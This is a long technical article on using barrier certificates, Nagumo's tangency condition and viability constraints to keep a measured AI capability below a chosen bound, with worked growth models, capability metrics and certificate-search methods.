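# Barrier certificates and viability constraints for keeping AI capability below a chosen bound

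## What it means to keep capability below a bound

A barrier certificate is a function that proves a changing system will never enter a set of forbidden states. Engineers use it and closely related techniques to keep cars at a safe distance and walking robots on their footholds. A viability constraint requires a steerable system to stay within its permitted states forever. Both ideas come from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. Their proposed use in artificial intelligence assumes that a single number can measure how capable an AI system is. The task is then to prove that this number will never rise above a level chosen beforehand.

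Nick Bostrom discussed limiting an AI's abilities in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under the name capability control. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains this as avoiding bad outcomes by limiting what an AI can do. One of his methods, stunting, restricts the system's abilities or its information, and Bostrom noted that it is hard to stunt a system enough to remove the danger while leaving it useful. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematics of proving such a limit to the 1940s, when Mitio Nagumo found the exact condition under which no path of a system leaves a given set. Viability theory later extended this work to systems with a controller, and barrier certificates appeared in the 2000s. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) applies this mathematics to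 AI capability, which it treats as a quantity that changes over time. It proposes barrier certificates and viability constraints to hold capability at or below a bound, but omits the design of the certificates.

### State, dynamics and throttle

Capability, written I, is the number that summarises what a system can do, and Ī is the highest value allowed. Predicting how capability will change usually requires knowing more than its current value. For example, two developers could both have systems at 100 today, but one has a fixed stock of computing power, or compute, while the other adds 5% a month. Their systems' capability would change differently, so the description has to include compute. The state, written x, is the full list of quantities that determine what happens at the next moment. Jafari and colleagues track four resources alongside capability: compute, data, energy and capital.

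The dynamics are the rule that turns the present state into a rate of change. For capability the rule reads

dI/dt = F(x, u),

and each resource has an equation of its own. The letter u stands for the control input, the part of the equation that people can set. Here it is a throttle: u = 1 means full speed, and lower values slow growth, down to u_min, the lowest value anyone can actually reach. In a data centre the throttle might be a cap on electrical power, a limit on training jobs, or an evaluation that a system must pass before work continues, all of which Jafari and colleagues list. Once somebody has fixed a policy for choosing u from the state, and provided F is reasonably smooth, the starting state determines the whole future path. That path is the trajectory.

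The permitted states are those with I ≤ Ī. They form a sublevel set, which is the set of all states where a quantity is at or below a given level. If the state consists of capability and compute, it can be drawn as a point in a plane, with compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. The sublevel set is then everything on or below the horizontal line at height Ī, however much compute there is. The headroom, h = Ī − I, is the distance left to the line. It is zero at the bound and negative above it.

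A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on control under imperfect knowledge, uses "safety" as a synonym for this property. Because the definition covers only trajectories that start inside the set, it gives no assurance about a system that is already over the bound. Bostrom's informal version of the idea had the same limitation. According to a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he held that developers must put capability control in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, since it may be impossible to constrain afterwards.

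A small model makes all this concrete, and the later sections use it again:

dI/dt = u · c · I, with c = 0.1 a month, I = 100 at the start, and Ī = 160.

At full speed, capability grows continuously at a rate of 10% per month, so I(t) = 100 · e^(0.1t), with t in months. It reaches the bound of 160 at t = ln(1.6)/0.1, or 4.7 months. The headroom, 160 − I(t), starts at 60, falls to 25 after three months, and is −22 after six. Holding the throttle at one half delays the crossing until 9.4 months, and holding it at one tenth delays it until 47 months. Capability eventually crosses the bound at any constant throttle above zero.

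In this model I is the whole state, because c never changes. Treating I as the whole state would be a mistake for the developer who adds compute. If the growth rate of capability is proportional to compute, c rises by 5% a month, and capability passes 160 after 4.2 months.

### Finite, bounded, and below the chosen bound

"Preventing runaway AI" can mean three different things. The weakest is that I has no finite-time blow-up, meaning that it does not become infinite at a finite date. A stronger claim is that I is bounded, meaning that it never exceeds some number, which may be unknown. The strongest claim, and the one that matters here, is that I never exceeds the chosen number Ī. Each claim implies the weaker ones but not the stronger ones. If Ī is 160, for example, a bounded system can still exceed it, and a system with no finite-time blow-up can still grow without bound.

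Blow-up requires feedback that is more than proportional, as in dI/dt = 0.001 · I². At I = 100 this grows by 10 points a month, as the running model does, but each doubling of capability quadruples the speed. The solution is I = 100/(1 − 0.1t), which reaches 200 at month 5, 1,000 at month 9 and 10,000 at month 9.9, and is undefined at month 10. Jafari and colleagues show more generally that if dI/dt is at least a · I^p, with a > 0 and p > 1, blow-up comes no later than I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p−1)), which for these numbers is again 10 months. If growth is at most proportional to I, with a limited growth rate, blow-up cannot happen. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing real capability by the blow-up date at the latest.

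The running model falls under the second half of that result. Its capability is finite at every date, so Jafari and colleagues do not count such growth as a singularity. Yet capability reaches 332 after one year, about 40,000 after five and about 16 million after ten. It passes any ceiling N above 100 after 10 · ln(N/100) months. Exponential growth therefore satisfies the claim about blow-up but violates the other two, and a correct proof that AI capability will not blow up does not rule out its passing 160 before the fifth month.

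Capability can have an upper limit and still exceed the chosen bound. Suppose growth slows as capability approaches a natural ceiling of 1,000, so that dI/dt = 0.1 · I · (1 − I/1000). Capability then stays below 1,000 forever but passes a chosen bound of 160 after 5.4 months.

| Growth law, starting from I = 100 | Finite at every date | Below some number forever | Below 160 forever | Passes 160 after |
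|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 · I² | no | no | no | 3.75 months |
| 0.1 · I | yes | no | no | 4.7 months |
| 0.1 · I · (1 − I/1000) | yes | yes | no | 5.4 months |
| 0.1 · I up to I = 150, then u = 0 | yes | yes | yes | never |

The last row is for a throttle that can stop growth completely. If u_min is 0.1 instead, capability grows from 150 at about 1% a month and passes 160 after about six and a half months.

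Forward invariance is weaker than the plain-language claim "below 160 forever". Ames and colleagues define it over the period for which the equations have a solution, and that period may end. Suppose the state includes compute, and compute goes to infinity in the model at month 10. Capability could stay below 160 for those ten months, and the set would count as forward invariant, but the model would give no prediction for month 11. A guarantee for all time therefore also needs a proof that every part of the state, including resources, stays finite.

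### What the number could be

Two existing measures are plausible candidates for I. The research organisation METR publishes time horizons for AI agents. An agent's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into one scale (Epoch AI, *Overview*).

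Neither the time horizon nor the index covers everything a system can do. The tasks behind the time horizon come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean a system can do all intellectual work that takes a person two hours. The index comes from a statistical model, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), that places AI models and benchmarks on the same scale. In the current version, an AI model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability, and more on easier ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a 90% credible interval for almost every value, so a proof about I has to allow for error in I.

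In the running model, a quantity with c = 0.1 doubles every 6.9 months, which is close to the measured growth of the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The model can therefore be read, only as an illustration, as a horizon growing from 100 minutes to 160. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, but this affects only systems far past 160 minutes.

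The same progress follows a different equation on the Epoch index, because a growth law for capability depends on the scale chosen to measure it. The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, with no maximum, according to its *FAQ*. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon. If that ratio held exactly, exponential growth in the horizon would be a straight line on the index, at 0.72 points a month. The bound of 160 minutes would lie 3.4 points above the starting value, and capability would still reach it after 4.7 months.

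Boundedness depends even more on the scale. If I is the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that a system solves, it can never exceed 100, so its boundedness provides no safety guarantee. The claim I ≤ Ī is less dependent on the scale, because it keeps its meaning under any change of scale that preserves the ranking of systems, as long as Ī is converted along with I. However, the time horizon and the Epoch index may rank systems differently, so a proof that one stays below a bound does not necessarily show that the other does.

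### Whose capability

I may describe a single trained model, a developer's whole research system, or the world frontier. These are different systems with different equations.

A trained model hardly has dynamics. Its internal parameters stay the same unless someone retrains it, and only how well people use it can still vary. For example, METR has to choose a scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) for every evaluation, and a better scaffold can bring out more from the same model. A developer's research system includes the staff, computers, data and existing models that help build the next model. For this system, I is the capability of the developer's best model. This is the natural reading of the running model, because a developer can slow its own training. The world frontier is the highest I that any developer has reached.

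A proof that one trained model stays below 160 does not bound its developer's capability, because the developer may be training a successor. A proof about one developer likewise does not bound the frontier. Suppose developer A follows the running model and has a perfect throttle that stops it at 150, while developer B starts at 90, grows at the same rate and has no throttle. B passes 160 after 5.75 months, so A's restraint delays the frontier's crossing by about one month. In the equations, A's throttle appears only in A's growth rate, so a policy that makes A's sublevel set forward invariant does not affect B's growth.

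Leading developers had models of nearly equal capability in 2025. In the table accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has an index value of 150.00, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November, has 149.93, with an interval from 146.57 to 152.57. A limit that held OpenAI at 149 would have ruled out GPT-5, but on the central estimate Anthropic's model would still have passed 149 less than four months after GPT-5's release. *Superintelligence 13* raises the general objection that an unconstrained AI can overtake a controlled one as soon as somebody else is less careful. It therefore compares capability control to slowing research, which is useful for buying time. The same summary allows that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as an uncontrolled one, or might help bring about a more stable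 situation.

A bound on the frontier would cover every developer by definition, but it requires a throttle that acts on all of them and a way to measure all of them. METR's published horizons are for public models, and METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable ones. A developer could have a model above Ī for months before it appeared in the series that the certificate is supposed to govern.

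## Nagumo's condition: when a trajectory cannot leave a set

The running model has a formula for capability at every date, so we can calculate when capability passes 160. Most growth equations have no such formula, but in 1942 Nagumo presented a test that works without one. A continuous trajectory can leave a set only through its boundary, so the test checks the direction of motion there.

Nagumo wrote in German, and no English text appeared until Menner and Lavretsky's *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (2024). According to Aubin's *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (1999), mathematicians apparently forgot the theorem and then rediscovered it many times over the next twenty years. Ames and colleagues date one rediscovery, by Jean-Michel Bony and Haïm Brezis, to around 1970, and think that the inventors of barrier certificates also found the condition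 independently. It is still used, for example in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026), which imposes it on the boundary of its candidate safe sets.

### Tangent directions and the theorem

The velocity of a state lists the rates of change of all its components. If the state is compute and capability, a velocity of (3, 16) means that compute rises by 3 units a month and capability by 16 points. A direction v is tangent to a closed set K at the point x if a short step along v either stays in K or misses it by a distance that is negligible compared with the step. With d for the distance to K and s for the length of the step, the definition is

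lim inf d(x + s·v, K) / s = 0 as s shrinks to 0.

Every direction is tangent at a point well inside the set. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) roughly describes the tangent directions at a boundary point as those that point into the set or along its edge. For example, at a point on the line I = 160, the velocities (3, 0) and (3, −1) are tangent to the set below the line. The velocity (3, 0.1) is not, because a step of length s ends 0.1·s above the line, so the ratio of that distance to s stays at 0.1 however short the step.

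Aubin's form of Nagumo's theorem applies to a closed set K and a velocity f(x) that varies continuously over K. From every starting state in K, at least one solution stays in K for some time if and only if f(x) is tangent to K at every x in K.

The easy half of the proof shows that tangency is necessary. If a trajectory starts at x and stays in K, its position after a short time s is in K and differs from x + s·f(x) by an amount that shrinks faster than s, so f(x) is tangent. To prove that tangency is sufficient, Aubin builds an approximate path from short straight steps and moves the end of each step to the nearest point of K. Tangency keeps these corrections small, and as the steps shrink the paths converge to a solution inside K. The result is useful here only if K is closed. Every system satisfies the condition on the open set I < 160, because a trajectory that starts at 159.9 stays below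 160 for a short time even at full speed. Aubin also shows that the solution inside K can be extended from some time to all time if the speed |f(x)| never exceeds c·(|x| + 1) for some constant c, because this bound stops compute or any other component from becoming infinite at a finite date.

The Bony–Brezis form describes the same condition with outward-pointing vectors, called exterior normals. The inner product of the velocity with every exterior normal must be zero or negative. On the line I = Ī the only normal direction points straight up, and its inner product with the velocity is simply the growth rate of capability. The theorem therefore reduces to

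F(x, u) ≤ 0 at every state with I = Ī,

where u is the throttle that the chosen policy sets in that state. The inequality has to hold along the whole line, at every level of compute. In the running model F is 16·u at the bound, so the throttle must be fully closed there. Jafari and colleagues assume a condition of this kind at the other end of the scale, F ≥ 0 at I = 0, so that capability cannot become negative.

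### From one solution to every solution

A guarantee that at least one solution stays below the bound is too weak, since nothing forces the real system to follow that one. Aubin calls a set viable if some solution stays and invariant if all do. The two properties coincide when each starting state has only one solution, which continuity of F does not ensure. A standard example is

dI/dt = 3(I − Ī)^(2/3).

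Growth is zero at the bound, so Nagumo's condition holds, and I = Ī is a solution. But I = Ī + t³ also starts at the bound and satisfies the equation, because its rate of change, 3t², equals 3(t³)^(2/3). With Ī = 160, this solution reaches 161 after one month and 168 after two. There are infinitely many other solutions, which stay at 160 for any length of time and then rise above it.

A badly chosen policy could produce this equation in the running model. The throttle u = 30(I − 160)^(2/3)/I does so exactly near the bound. If capability starts at 152, the throttle starts at 0.79 and closes gradually until capability reaches 160 after two months and stops growing. The equation then permits capability either to stay at 160 or to grow again as the throttle reopens, reaching 168 by month four.

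The growth rate in this example rises too steeply just above the bound. At an overshoot of 0.001 points, growth is 0.03 points a month, or 30 times the overshoot, and at 0.000001 points, growth is 300 times the overshoot. A Lipschitz condition excludes this by requiring a constant K such that growth rates at two states never differ by more than K times the distance between the states. Under this condition, if F ≤ 0 at the bound, an overshoot y grows no faster than K·y, so y(t) ≤ y(0)·e^(Kt) and an overshoot that starts at zero stays at zero.

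Menner and Lavretsky's translation shows that Nagumo needed the Lipschitz condition only between points just outside the set and the nearest points in it. Whether all solutions stay in the set therefore depends on growth slightly above Ī, where a developer that respects the bound has no data. The condition is still mild for the growth laws considered so far, all of which satisfy it, and Jafari and colleagues assume it for F. But a policy can make it fail, so Ames and colleagues require the controller to be Lipschitz as well.

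*Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) replaces the Lipschitz condition with a weaker one based on travel time. Suppose that just above the bound, capability grows at a positive rate φ(w), where w is the overshoot. The time needed to climb from 0 to y is then the integral of 1/φ from 0 to y. For φ(w) = 3w^(2/3) the integral is y^(1/3), so reaching an overshoot of 8 points takes two months. For φ(w) = K·w the integral is infinite, so capability never rises above the bound. Jafari and colleagues use an integral of the same form, taken from today's capability to infinity, to rule out blow-up.

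### A boundary check that always passes

In practice, an engineer describes the permitted set with a function that is positive inside it and zero on the boundary, then checks that the function is not decreasing at the boundary. For the headroom h = Ī − I, the check is again F ≤ 0. Some other functions describe the same set, but passing the check with them does not show that the trajectory stays inside it.

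Like h, the cubed headroom (Ī − I)³ is positive below the bound, zero at it and negative above it. Its rate of change is −3(Ī − I)²·F, which is zero at the bound whatever F is. In the running model at full speed, the cubed headroom falls at about 48 a month when one point of headroom is left, about 0.48 a month when a tenth of a point is left, and not at all at 160. The check therefore passes, even though capability crosses 160 at 16 points a month. Konda and colleagues give the same example in the form h = x³ with dx/dt = −1.

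This does not contradict Nagumo's theorem, because an upward velocity of 16 is not tangent to the set. The mistake comes from using a function whose gradient (its slope with respect to each component of the state) is zero on the boundary. Checking only the boundary is valid if the gradient is nonzero at every point on it. This requirement is easy to overlook. Ames and colleagues point out that an earlier paper with the main theorem on control barrier functions did not state it, although the proof depended on it. The plain headroom has slope −1 in I everywhere, so it is safe to use.

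### If capability never falls, growth has to stop

For AI, Nagumo's condition leads to a demanding conclusion by a short argument.

1. The set of all states with I ≤ Ī is forward invariant.
2. A trajectory that stays in a set has a tangent velocity, so F ≤ 0 at every state with I = Ī.
3. Capability never falls, so F ≥ 0 at every state.
4. Therefore F = 0 at every state with I = Ī.

Step 2 uses only the easy half of the theorem and is hard to dispute. Step 1 requires more than an individual developer may need. For example, a policy might close the throttle permanently when capability reaches 150, but be written so that it would reopen the throttle if capability were at 158. A developer starting from 100 never reaches 158, although the set I ≤ 160 is not invariant. The smaller set I ≤ 150 is invariant, so the argument applies with 150 as the bound. The bound of 160 limits the developer's total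 future growth to 60 points, but growth need not reach zero by any particular date. Under dI/dt = 0.1·(160 − I), capability starting at 100 still grows by 2.2 points a month after ten months and by 0.8 after twenty, and never reaches the bound.

Slowing down is therefore not enough, because in the running model any constant throttle above zero eventually takes capability past the bound. Growth that the throttle does not affect has the same result. If better scaffolds for existing models add half a point a month while all training is stopped, 10 points of headroom last 20 months.

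Zero growth also leaves no margin for error. If F at the bound is actually 0.1 points a month instead of zero, capability is 1.2 points over the bound after a year. Nagumo proved that a strict inequality, F < 0 on the boundary, keeps every solution inside even without a Lipschitz condition. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) develops a strict version of the theorem whose proof allows for small disturbances of the velocity. Both results would require capability to be falling at the bound, so neither can be used there if capability never falls.

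### Can capability be lowered?

Step 3 is the weakest premise. Jafari and colleagues build it into their equations, where F is a positive factor multiplied by an effort term. The effort term combines compute, data and algorithmic efficiency, and it cannot be negative. In that model, taking away compute slows improvement but never reverses it. Real developers have more options, and the effect of those options depends on whose capability the variable I describes.

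| Whose capability | Withdrawing the best model | Deleting its weights | Cutting inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained model | unchanged, though fewer people can use it | gone, if no copy survives | lower while the cut lasts |
| One developer | falls to the next-best model, if staff also stop using the withdrawn one | falls to the next-best model until the developer trains a replacement | lower, if the cut covers internal use |
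| World frontier | falls to the next-best model anywhere | falls to the next-best model anywhere | lower only if every leading developer cuts |

Cutting inference compute, the computing power a model uses while running, lowers I only if I measures the system as people run it. If I means the best performance anyone could get from the model's weights (its internal parameters), the cut doesn't lower I, because whoever holds the weights can restore the compute.

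The premise can fail for a developer. If its best model is at 158 and the next at 140, withdrawing the first lowers I by 18 points. But the data, the code and the staff's knowledge remain in the state x, and growth continues. At full speed, the remaining model climbs from 140 to 158 in 1.2 months, so the developer would have to withdraw a model every 1.2 months to stay below 160. Each withdrawal must also happen before I crosses 160, because a later correction does not restore forward invariance.

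The premise is close to true at the frontier. On Epoch AI's central estimates, removing the better of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 would have lowered the maximum of the two by only 0.07 points. If the frontier is defined as the highest score reached so far, it cannot fall at all.

### Changing the scale

The argument still holds if capability is measured on a different scale. An increasing change of scale J = g(I) leaves the permitted states and the trajectories the same, provided Ī becomes g(Ī), so forward invariance carries over. The new growth rate is g′(I)·F, which is positive, negative or zero exactly when F is, as long as the slope g′ is positive and finite.

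Finite-time blow-up, by contrast, depends on the scale used to measure capability. Under the law dI/dt = 0.001·I², capability that starts at 100 becomes infinite at month 10. Measured as J = 100 − 10,000/I, the same capability starts at 0, rises by a steady 10 points a month and reaches only 100 at month 10. The bound of 160 on I becomes 37.5 on J, and capability passes it after 3.75 months on either scale. Changing the scale can also introduce a blow-up. If a system solves 50% of a set of tasks and gains one percentage point a month, its odds of success, p/(1 − p), become infinite at month 50.

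Jafari and colleagues claim that their results on blow-up hold only under a change of the units and zero point of capability I, J = aI + b with a > 0, and, for some of their tests, under monotone rescalings of individual benchmark losses. Their preferred scale uses logarithms to measure how far benchmark losses (error scores) have fallen towards fixed floors, so it has a highest value. For a single benchmark with a starting loss of 0.8 and a floor of 0.2, capability starts at 0 and cannot exceed ln 4, or about 1.39, unless the loss falls below its supposed floor. On this scale I cannot become infinite, but its growth rate still could, which they also count as a singularity.

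The two counterexamples show why the slope condition on g matters. If a system crosses the bound at a constant one point a month and we relabel its overshoot y as y³, the new growth rate is 3y², or 3(y³)^(2/3). This is the equation that satisfied Nagumo's condition and still allowed capability to leave the set. Cubing is increasing, so it preserves the bound and the crossing, but its slope is zero at y = 0, so the relabeled growth rate is zero there even though y is still growing.

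### Growth in jumps

Nagumo's theorem applies to states that change continuously. Suppose a developer's capability stays constant between releases and rises by 15% with each new model, going from 100 to 115, 132, 152 and then 175. Between releases F is zero at every state, so the condition F ≤ 0 holds at the bound of 160. But the fourth release takes capability from 152 to 175 without passing through 160.

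*Barrier Certificates Revisited* (Dai, Gan and colleagues, 2013) treats hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with jumps. For each jump, the model specifies the states from which it may occur and a function R that gives the state afterwards. Proving safety with an inductive invariant requires a property that both the continuous motion and every jump preserve. For capability, this adds the condition R(I) ≤ Ī at every permitted state I from which a jump is possible. Discrete-time control theory has its own versions of this condition. If each release raised capability by 15%, the developer would have to stop releasing models once capability exceeded 139, which is well inside the set, where the boundary condition imposes no constraint. Withdrawing a model is also a jump, but it lowers capability and so cannot break the bound.

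Jafari and colleagues assume that I changes continuously, but their benchmark protocol allows jumps in the losses used to calculate it, and they leave discontinuities to future work. They derive the continuous equation from step-by-step improvement by letting the time between updates shrink to zero. How well this fits a developer depends on what counts as its best model. Capability moves in jumps if only finished models count, and in much smaller steps if every version saved during training counts. In the second case, the developer would have to evaluate those versions during the run to know that it was approaching 160.

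## Barrier certificates: proving the bound without solving the equations

Nagumo's condition tests a set that somebody has already chosen. When the set I ≤ Ī fails the test, a smaller invariant set may still keep the developer below the bound, and barrier certificates are a way to find one. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, start from a set of possible starting states and a set of forbidden states. For capability, the starting set can be the developer's present state, and the forbidden set is I > Ī. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

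1. B ≤ 0 at every starting state.
2. B > 0 at every forbidden state.
3. B does not increase along any trajectory.

The third condition seems to require knowledge of the trajectories, but the chain rule removes this need. For a state made up of capability I and a resource R,

dB/dt = (∂B/∂I) · dI/dt + (∂B/∂R) · dR/dt,

and the growth equations give everything on the right as a function of the present state. Checking the condition is therefore a matter of algebra at each state.

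The three conditions guarantee that no trajectory from a starting state reaches a forbidden state. B is zero or negative at every starting state and never increases along a trajectory, so it stays zero or negative. Since B is positive at every forbidden state, the trajectory cannot reach one. The same argument covers unknown disturbances, provided that B does not increase under any value the disturbance can take.

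### A certificate that needs a second state

The obvious candidate, B = I − Ī, is the headroom with its sign reversed. It meets the first two conditions but fails the third whenever capability grows, because its rate of change is the growth rate of capability. In the running model at full speed, no other function meets all three conditions either, because capability passes 160.

The candidate also fails in systems that are safe. Suppose that growth uses up a resource that nobody replaces:

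dI/dt = kR and dR/dt = −kR,

with k > 0, I = 100, R = 50 and Ī = 160. R could be a fixed allotment of computing hours, measured by the points of capability they can buy. I − 160 increases for as long as any of the resource is left. No other function of capability alone works either, since it would have to rise from zero or below at I = 100 to a positive value above 160.

The function B = I + R − Ī does work. Its rate of change is kR − kR = 0. It equals −10 at the start, and it is positive at every forbidden state because R cannot be negative. So capability never passes 160. In fact, I + R stays at 150, so capability never passes 150.

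This system is simple enough to solve, and the solution I(t) = 150 − 50e^(−kt) agrees with the certificate. With k = 0.1 a month, capability is 131.6 after ten months. The certificate proves more than the solution for one value of k, because k cancels and the proof therefore holds even if k is unknown or changes from month to month.

The proof depends on how much capability each unit of the resource adds. If better algorithms raise this yield from 1 point to α points, the constant quantity becomes I + αR, which starts at 100 + 50α. Capability stays within the bound of 160 for yields up to 1.2. At a yield of 1.3, it approaches 165 and exceeds the bound.

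The certificate also shows which states below the bound are dangerous. A developer with capability 155 and 50 units left satisfies I ≤ 160, but B is 45 and capability is on course to reach 205.

The proof fails if somebody adds r units of the resource each month, because then dR/dt = r − kR and dB/dt = r, which is positive. No other certificate would work either, because capability now crosses the bound. With k = 0.1, it crosses after 23.7 months if r = 1 and after 110 months if r = 0.1. If the developer's sales pay for the resource, so that r is 1% of I, it crosses after about 21 months.

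A data centre normally replenishes computing hours in this way, supplying new ones every month for as long as it runs. A cap on the total hours ever spent on training would restore the certificate, but a cap on the size of the data centre would not. If S is the amount the developer may still add, B = I + R + S − 160 is constant again, and the proof holds for any S up to 10.

### Checking everywhere or only where B = 0

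The third condition restricts B at every state, even far below the bound. The main theorem of Prajna and Jadbabaie uses a weaker condition that, like Nagumo's, applies only at the boundary. It requires that B not increase at states where B = 0.

As they stated it, this weaker condition is known to be unsound (Liu, 2020, *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*). The cubed headroom of the previous section, with its sign reversed, is a counterexample. Prajna's doctoral thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005), gives two sound versions. The strict version requires B to be decreasing wherever B = 0. The other is non-strict but requires a nonzero gradient and a Lipschitz velocity, as Nagumo's boundary check does.

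The differences matter when a throttle closes gradually. For example, dI/dt = 0.1 · (160 − I) keeps capability that starts at 100 below 160. The results below use B = I − 160.

| Requirement on dB/dt | Result for B = I − 160 |
|---|---|
| Zero or negative everywhere | fails, because B rises from −60 towards 0 |
| Negative where B = 0 | fails, because dB/dt is exactly 0 there |
| Zero or negative where B = 0, with nonzero gradient and Lipschitz velocity | holds |
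| At most −0.1 · B everywhere | holds with equality |

The last row is a case of the condition dB/dt ≤ λB, a compromise from *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013). If λ is negative, B can rise as long as it slows down as it approaches zero. In a small example from *Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares* (2018), a relaxation of this kind certifies a much larger region than the everywhere condition does.

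A different B can satisfy the everywhere condition for the gradual throttle, but only if it is zero from 100 to 160 and positive above 160. No polynomial has that shape, so the standard search method, which looks for polynomials, can't find one.

The everywhere condition nevertheless makes certificates easier to compute. If two functions satisfy all three conditions, so does any weighted average of them. The certificates therefore form a convex set, which convex optimisation can search directly.

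### Searching for B

The search starts with a template with unknown coefficients, such as B = b₀ + b₁I + b₂R. In the resource example with b₁ = 1, the first condition becomes b₀ + 100 + 50b₂ ≤ 0, the second becomes b₀ ≥ −160, and the third becomes b₂ ≥ 1. If b₂ = 1, any b₀ from −160 to −150 satisfies all three.

Templates of higher degree raise a harder problem, which is to decide whether a polynomial such as −dB/dt is ever negative. This is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore demand something stronger that a computer can check, namely that the polynomial is a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y², so it cannot be negative. A polynomial p is a sum of squares exactly when

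p = ZᵀQZ,

where Z lists the products of powers of the variables up to half the degree of p, and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, can find such a Q together with the coefficients of B.

Most of the conditions have to hold only on part of the state space, and the method handles this with multipliers. For example, to prove that B is positive wherever I ≥ 161 and R ≥ 0, one can write B = 1 + 1 · (I − 161) + 1 · R. The first term is 1 and the others are not negative on that region. Both multipliers are 1 here, but in general they are unknown sums of squares that the solver also has to find.

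When the condition on B applies only where B = 0, the problem is no longer convex, because the unknown B is multiplied by another unknown. Prajna and Jadbabaie then fix one of the two, solve for the other, and alternate. They used this method on a three-variable system whose controller switches on and off, to prove that one variable never exceeds 5 in absolute value under disturbances of up to 1. The first certificate covered disturbances up to 0.005, the second up to 0.625, and the third up to 1. They deliberately started with a small disturbance, so 0.005 does not measure how much they could have proved with the condition applied everywhere.

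The cost depends mainly on the size of Q. For n state variables and a polynomial of degree 2d, Q has (n + d)!/(n! d!) rows:

| State variables | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 21 | 56 | 126 |
| 10 | 66 | 286 | 1,001 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 176,851 | 4,598,126 |

For polynomials of a fixed degree, the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Prajna reports applying the method successfully to a NASA life-support system with ten continuous variables and six operating modes. Capability and the four resources that Jafari and colleagues track make only five variables, which the method can easily handle. A state that included every parameter of a large AI model would have too many, and some researchers represent B by a neural network instead of a polynomial. *Vector Certificates for ω-regular Specifications* (2026) reports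 that using several simple functions together also saved effort, by allowing polynomials of lower degree and drastically cutting computing time.

The growth equations must also be polynomial, although a change of variable often makes them so. For example, substituting z = √I turns dI/dt = a · I^1.5 into dz/dt = a · z²/2. A failed search is not evidence of danger, because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares, and a certificate may exist only at a higher degree.

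### When a safe system must have a certificate

If capability stays below the bound forever, a certificate must exist, provided B may be any function. One such B is 0 at every state the system can reach and 1 everywhere else. For systems that move in discrete steps, *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) accordingly treats safety and the existence of a certificate as equivalent. But writing down this B requires already knowing every reachable state, which the method was supposed to avoid. For continuous growth, B must also be differentiable, and its existence then depends on further assumptions.

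Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, proved the first general result of this kind. They showed that, if the sets of states are closed and bounded and some differentiable function strictly decreases at every state in the modelled region, the system is safe if and only if a certificate of the everywhere kind exists. Their proof treats the search for B as an optimisation problem whose dual is a search for a flow of mass from the starting set to the forbidden set. If no B exists, then such a flow exists, and since mass can move only along trajectories, some trajectory must be unsafe.

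The assumption fails if the region contains an equilibrium, a state where nothing changes, because no function of the state can change over time there. This excludes the resource example, in which every state with R = 0 is an equilibrium, and any policy that brings the whole system to rest below the bound. Prajna and Rantzer can sometimes remove a neighbourhood of the equilibrium from the region, but only if no trajectory both enters and leaves that neighbourhood and it contains no starting or forbidden states. A certificate may still exist when the assumption fails, and I + R − 160 is an example.

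Later results replace this assumption with robustness. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, calls a system robustly safe if it stays safe when a disturbance changes its velocity by up to some fixed ε > 0 at every moment. Wisniewski and Sloth had used robustness to prove a converse theorem for Morse–Smale systems, which are roughly those that settle into one of finitely many equilibria or cycles, all of which survive small changes to the equations. Ratschan removed that restriction, proving that a robustly safe system has a strict certificate if the permitted states form a bounded set and the starting and forbidden sets do not overlap or touch.

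His construction uses the set of states that the disturbed system can reach. It assigns each state near the edge of this set the time until its trajectory enters the set, which is negative if the trajectory has already entered. This time falls by one month every month, and robustness ensures that it varies continuously from state to state. The certificate is a smoothed version of this time.

Liu built a stronger certificate from a Lyapunov function, which decreases along trajectories as they approach a chosen set. This certificate tolerates any disturbance smaller than those the system itself withstands. He also found that Ratschan's proof seems to rely on the unstated assumption that the states reachable under disturbance stay at least some fixed distance from the forbidden set.

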